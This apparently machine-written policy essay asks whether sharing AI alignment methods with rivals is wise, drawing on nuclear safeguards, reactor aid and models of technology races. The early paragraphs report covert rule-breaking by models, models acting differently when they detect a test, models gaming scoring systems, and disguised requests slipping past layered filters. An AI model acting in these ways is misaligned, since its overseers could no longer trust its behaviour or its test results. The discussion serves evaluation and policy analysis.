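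In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported on a version of deliberative alignment that they had designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules. Covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement was probably real, but a recipient who repeated the work would get the same figure and still not know how much of the improvement would persist in ordinary use.

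Models can also pass a test without doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by the evaluator METR on leading models that exploited the scoring system or visible test cases instead of completing the work. They rightly caution that such cases don't show how common the behavior is.

Even a test with no failures provides little evidence about rare ones. By the formula for accidents, 10,000 test conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 30,000 times a day. AI developers often combine refusal training with a second model that screens the answers, but they can't yet simply multiply the two failure rates, as Sandia did, because one cleverly disguised request may get past both.

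Results from one model are a poor guide to the next. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card, o1 made false claims 16% of the time on the company's test of questions about people, while its stronger successor, o3, did so 33% of the time. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Developers can and do repeat their tests on each new model, but a rival that receives an alignment technique today has to judge whether it will work on models that don't exist yet, which may be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

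A recipient can still test a shared technique. It can train one copy of its model with the method and another without it, then compare them on tests the giver has never seen. This comparison should show whether the method is useless, and would probably expose a crude trick. It can't rule out a rare or well-hidden failure, whether or not the giver intended one.

### Nuclear safeguards that failed

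One objection is that this comparison makes nuclear safeguards look more reliable than they were. A thief could wire around an early PAL, and other safeguards failed in service. The W47, a submarine warhead, had a safety wire in its core that a mechanism was supposed to withdraw before use. The wire tended to break after long storage, so for a time much of the American submarine fleet carried warheads that wouldn't have worked.

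On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. According to Weaver, only a low-voltage switch still set to "safe" kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Sandia National Laboratories counted 25 switches of that kind that operated by accident between 1961 and 1981, because of faulty equipment or human error.

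Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford and author of *The Limits of Safety*, goes further and argues that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of a book on nuclear accidents, he writes that each added precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators false confidence. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure came loose inside the reactor at the Fermi 1 nuclear power plant near Detroit. It blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

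In Sagan's example, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana in August 2007, believing they were carrying conventional ones. Several people should have checked the missiles, and each assumed that someone else had. The bomber sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Adding another check might have made each person a little more confident that the others were checking. AI companies face the same danger when staff who review a model's work know that an automated monitor is reviewing it too.

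Sagan's objection weakens any claim that PALs reached a level of reliability that AI alignment techniques have yet to match. A lock that passes its bench test can still fail because of age, fire or careless handling. But the bomb over Goldsboro could not detect a test and change its behavior, as an AI model might, and Sandia's engineers could learn how its parts failed by burning more parts of the same kind.

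The 1968 standard also gave engineers a number to cite when arguing about older weapons that didn't meet it, though those weapons stayed on alert until 1990, a shameful delay. A government weighing a rival's alignment technique has no equivalent standard. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad safety test that developers apply consistently to leading models. Organizations choose their own attacks, number of attempts and judges, so a rival could report an excellent safety score in good faith and the recipient still wouldn't know what it meant.

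## Whether sharing leaves the giver safer

Suppose a recipient adopts a rival's safety method and confirms that it works. Each use of the recipient's system is then less likely to cause an accident, but the giver may be no safer, because the recipient can respond by using the system more often or in riskier ways. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefit of new safety equipment in cars by driving more dangerously, though later researchers mostly found a smaller effect.

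### Ready weapons and old reactors

A country without reliable locks can control its nuclear weapons by storing the core of each weapon in one place and the rest in another, so that a thief or a rebellious officer has to get both. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who studies the command of nuclear forces, warned that PALs could encourage a country to give up this precaution and keep its weapons assembled and ready. A lock would still protect those weapons against theft. But after a false warning of attack, leaders could send the codes within minutes, whereas assembling the weapons might have given them hours to discover the mistake.

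Some Americans had the same fear about the Soviet Union in the 1960s. They thought locks might let Moscow, which then stored many warheads away from their missiles, put more of its force on alert. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in silos with warheads attached. Locks may have made Soviet leaders more comfortable with this, but their stronger motive was that an American attack could have destroyed missiles that took hours to prepare.

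Power plants provide a better record of the problem. In July 1992 the leaders of seven industrial countries announced a plan to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. Fifty-eight of these were running in the former Soviet Union and in central and eastern Europe, and Western experts thought 25 of them had designs too old to upgrade economically. Fifteen were of the type that exploded at Chernobyl. The riskiest reactors had poor emergency cooling and no containment structure, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. The donors wanted to make these reactors less dangerous to run until their owners could close them.

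Critics objected that an owner has less reason to close a reactor once someone else has paid to make it safer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal programs for Congress, warned in *Nuclear Safety* (1994) that the aid might encourage countries to keep running the reactors unless they had committed to closing them. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) reported that none of the riskiest reactors had closed and that Armenia had restarted one.

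By 2000 the United States and 20 other countries and international organizations had contributed about $1.9 billion in aid. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) reports that Ukraine had shut one reactor at Chernobyl, but the 25 reactors of greatest concern were still running. Some experts told the auditors that the aid had encouraged the countries to keep them running. Russia's economy minister said in May 1999 that foreign aid was helping the country modernize its reactors, including the ones the donors wanted closed.

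Running a reactor for longer can cancel the benefit of making it safer. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year and its owner plans to close it in five years. The total risk is about 0.5%. If an upgrade halves the yearly risk but leads the owner to run the reactor for 15 years instead, the total risk rises to about 0.75%.

Most of the reactors would probably have kept running without the aid, because their owners needed the electricity and thousands of people worked at each plant. In 1994 the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that replacing the least safe plants would take eight to ten years and cost about $20 billion, more than ten times what the donors had given by 2000. Experts from 32 countries and international organizations agreed in 1999 that the aid had made the reactors safer, though American specialists cautioned that nobody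 could say by how much.

The donors had more success when they offered something the owners wanted more than the reactors. The European Union made closing the riskiest reactors a condition of membership, and Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had shut theirs by the end of 2009. Russia had no such incentive and was still running several Chernobyl-type reactors in the 2020s. A government can't attach such a condition to an alignment technique it has already published.

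### How much extra use cancels the benefit

RAND's argument that better brakes can help a rival drive faster applies the same reasoning to AI. The arithmetic is simple:

expected accidents = number of uses × accidents per use

Suppose a military sends AI-controlled drones on 1,000 missions a year and 4% of them end in an accident, which makes 40 accidents. A shared safety method cuts the accident rate by 25%, to 3%. With the same number of missions there are 30 accidents. If confidence in the drones leads commanders to order 1,333 missions, there are 40 again, and with 1,500 missions there are 45. The method therefore reduces accidents only if use grows by less than a third. In general, if a method cuts accidents per use by a fraction f, the growth in use that cancels the benefit is

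f / (1 − f)

| Cut in accidents per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The larger a safety improvement is, the harder it is for increased use to cancel it. A method that halves the accident rate still reduces the total number of accidents unless use doubles or more.

Only the growth that the method causes should count. If the military was going to double its missions anyway, it would have had 80 accidents without the method and 60 with it. People are using AI more for many reasons besides safety, so a critic could easily blame a safety method for growth that would have happened without it.

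The formula also treats all accidents as equally bad. If people trust the safer AI with weapons, as RAND fears, and each accident then does twice as much harm, 30 accidents would be worse than the original 40. RAND concedes that exchanging nontechnical advice, such as risk management procedures, could have the same effect. The nontechnical cooperation it prefers therefore does more to protect American secrets than to prevent risk compensation.

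### What the recipient's gain costs the giver

Up to this point the nuclear comparison holds up fairly well. It fails over what else the recipient gains.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built forces that could survive an attack and then destroy the attacker. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that once a country can do this, more weapons add little military value. Safer Soviet warheads didn't weaken the American ability to retaliate, so the United States lost very little by helping to make them safer.

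AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Stafford and Trager argue that "more is better" to a greater degree in a race for AI than in traditional arms races, since each advance can bring new income and military options, and a large enough breakthrough might let one country dominate the others. In their model, a country gets the full benefit of a piece of AI knowledge that only it has, but if it shares that knowledge, each side gets half. The giver therefore loses some of the benefit even if the recipient never causes an accident or misuses what it learns.

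A government deciding whether to share a method has to weigh this cost against the accidents it would prevent:

giver's net benefit = harm avoided − cost of the recipient's relative gain

In an invented case, accidents with a rival's AI cost the giver an expected $20 billion a year. A safety method would cut accidents per use by 25% and make the rival's AI 2% more capable. If use stays the same, the giver avoids $5 billion in harm a year. Whether the giver should share the method depends on how much the rival's extra capability costs it. Each 1% might cost the giver $1 billion a year in a relaxed rivalry, or $4 billion in a close race. The table also includes a lock that prevents accidents equally well but adds no capability.

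| Case | Growth in use | Harm avoided | Cost of the rival's gain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed rivalry | None | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Relaxed rivalry | 20% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| Close race | None | $5 billion | $8 billion | −$3 billion |
| Lock with no capability gain | 20% | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| Lock with no capability gain | 50% | −$2.5 billion | $0 | −$2.5 billion |

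The first three rows use the same method. The giver gains $3 billion by sharing it in a relaxed rivalry but loses $3 billion in a close race. If use does not grow, the gains and losses balance when each 1% of capability costs the giver $2.5 billion. The case for sharing PALs was much simpler because, with a lock, the giver needs to worry only about how much more the recipient will use the system.

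### Testing Sheehan's rule of thumb

The invented method has the same percentages as Sheehan's example of a technique worth sharing even with adversaries. He gives the example while discussing how the two countries might share tests for dangerous capabilities, and he acknowledges that learning to test for a capability can be close to learning to build it. He wants officials to monitor the balance closely and to discuss testing only in general terms if the technical details seem too risky.

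Sheehan's instinct is sound, but the two percentages can't be compared as they stand. "25 percent safer" could mean that a model gives a quarter fewer harmful answers on a test, has a quarter fewer accidents per use, or is a quarter less likely to cause a catastrophe in a given year. A model could improve on the first measure without improving on the third. The value of a 25 percent reduction also depends on the initial risk. Cutting a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe by a quarter is an enormous benefit, while the same cut to a 1 in a million chance may not justify the diplomatic effort.

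The 2% figure is also unclear. A test score rises by 2% when it goes from 50% to 51%, and also when it goes from 98% to almost 100%, but in the second case the model now makes hardly any errors. If the figure instead means that a developer improves its models 2% more with each new generation, the advantage grows to about 22% after ten generations. Neither number measures how much the improvement helps a rival or harms the giver.

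To use the rule, a government would have to convert both percentages into the same unit, such as money, lives or a broader measure of national security. It would need to estimate how much harm from the rival's AI would reach its own territory, how much more the rival would use a safer model, and how much it would lose if the rival became slightly stronger. It should count these effects only for the months before the rival would have found the method anyway. Nobody can make these estimates precisely, but officials can ask which of them would have to be wrong to reverse the decision. For a method that adds almost no capability, only the estimate of increased use could plausibly do so.

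### What models of technology races predict

The arithmetic so far takes the recipient's response as given. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how two rival states would choose to act in a race to use a powerful new technology.

Each state in the model has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every round each has the same chance of moving up a level. Each state knows the other's level. In each round, each decides whether to use the technology and, if so, which version. A state at level 2 can use its most powerful version, which is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

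The race ends when one state wins or either causes a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call "enmity." Losing is therefore always better than a disaster, but the difference shrinks as enmity increases.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster per attempt, and one state starts a level ahead. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome. If the most powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states hold back at first, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

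Now suppose safety researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% per attempt. With the example's other settings unchanged, the chance of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17% under the model's rules, because both states then think the powerful version is worth the gamble.

Aviation probably followed a similar pattern. Very few people died in plane crashes when flying was so dangerous that hardly anyone did it. Deaths rose as planes became safe enough to carry passengers, and fell only after planes had become much safer.

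Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially. Researchers might also make a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states will choose it over the powerful one. But when enmity is high, states may already be using their most powerful versions, in which case any improvement in safety helps. This implies that sharing safety methods prevents the most disasters among bitter rivals, whose gains also harm the giver most.

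A related model, by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues, suggests that the example is extreme. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before, because companies have used the extra safety to build more powerful systems. Any company that held back would have fallen behind.

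The exception is a company that already pushes its models so hard that further performance would be prohibitively expensive. It can't trade the extra safety for performance, so its systems become less risky. In this model, a small safety improvement therefore does more good when a reckless developer adopts it than when a fairly careful one does. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, which it thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice. Risk compensation usually cancels some of the benefit, as it does with seatbelts, although competition can cancel all of it.

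Both models also depend on the competitors judging risk correctly. A government that thinks its AI is safer than it is might take the gamble even if no one shared a safety method with it. If it also learned from a shared method how dangerous its system was, it might become more cautious. Neither model includes this benefit.

### Helping a rival catch up

The net benefit formula treats any gain by the recipient as a loss to the giver. Stafford and colleagues found an exception. If enmity is high and even the laggard's basic technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard takes risks because it has little other hope. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger of a disaster falls. But if enmity is moderate or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it doesn't use the technology, and helping it catch up makes the race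 more dangerous.

An experiment supports part of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so appetite for risk didn't fully explain their choices. The pattern matches what the model predicts for a capable laggard, but people playing a game are weak evidence of how governments would act, since governments have advisers and far more to lose.

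Helping such a rival could therefore make the giver safer even if the help also gives the rival some capability. This is a risky basis for policy, because a government would have to know whether its rival was desperate and capable or too far behind to compete. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to adjust the gap, and in their model lower enmity never increases the danger.

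Sharing a method also reveals something about how advanced the giver is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut back drastically on safety to win when they learn they are close. On balance, a race is less dangerous when both sides know each other's capabilities, except when a small lead is nearly enough to guarantee victory. This partly supports Sheehan's case for regular talks, which is that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it is racing recklessly.

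Stafford and Trager examine a more ambitious arrangement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers share civil technology with countries that agree not to build weapons. In the AI version, the leader shares its older discoveries and the laggard gives up trying to build the most transformative AI. The leader is then sure to build it first, and both sides suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. The laggard doesn't have to trust the leader, because it can resume racing if the leader stops sharing.

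This bargain can be fragile. In one of their examples, both states accept it only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather race if the lead is one, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself if the lead is three or more.

Sheehan opposes a different trade, in which China would promise to do more on safety if the United States loosened its controls on chip exports. He thinks a country that works on safety only as a concession won't do it well. His objection is weaker against Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the laggard would stop a project, because a country can stop a project without being sincere. Stafford and Trager also think a rival would struggle to hide a large project, since it would have to hire many people and acquire a lot of equipment.
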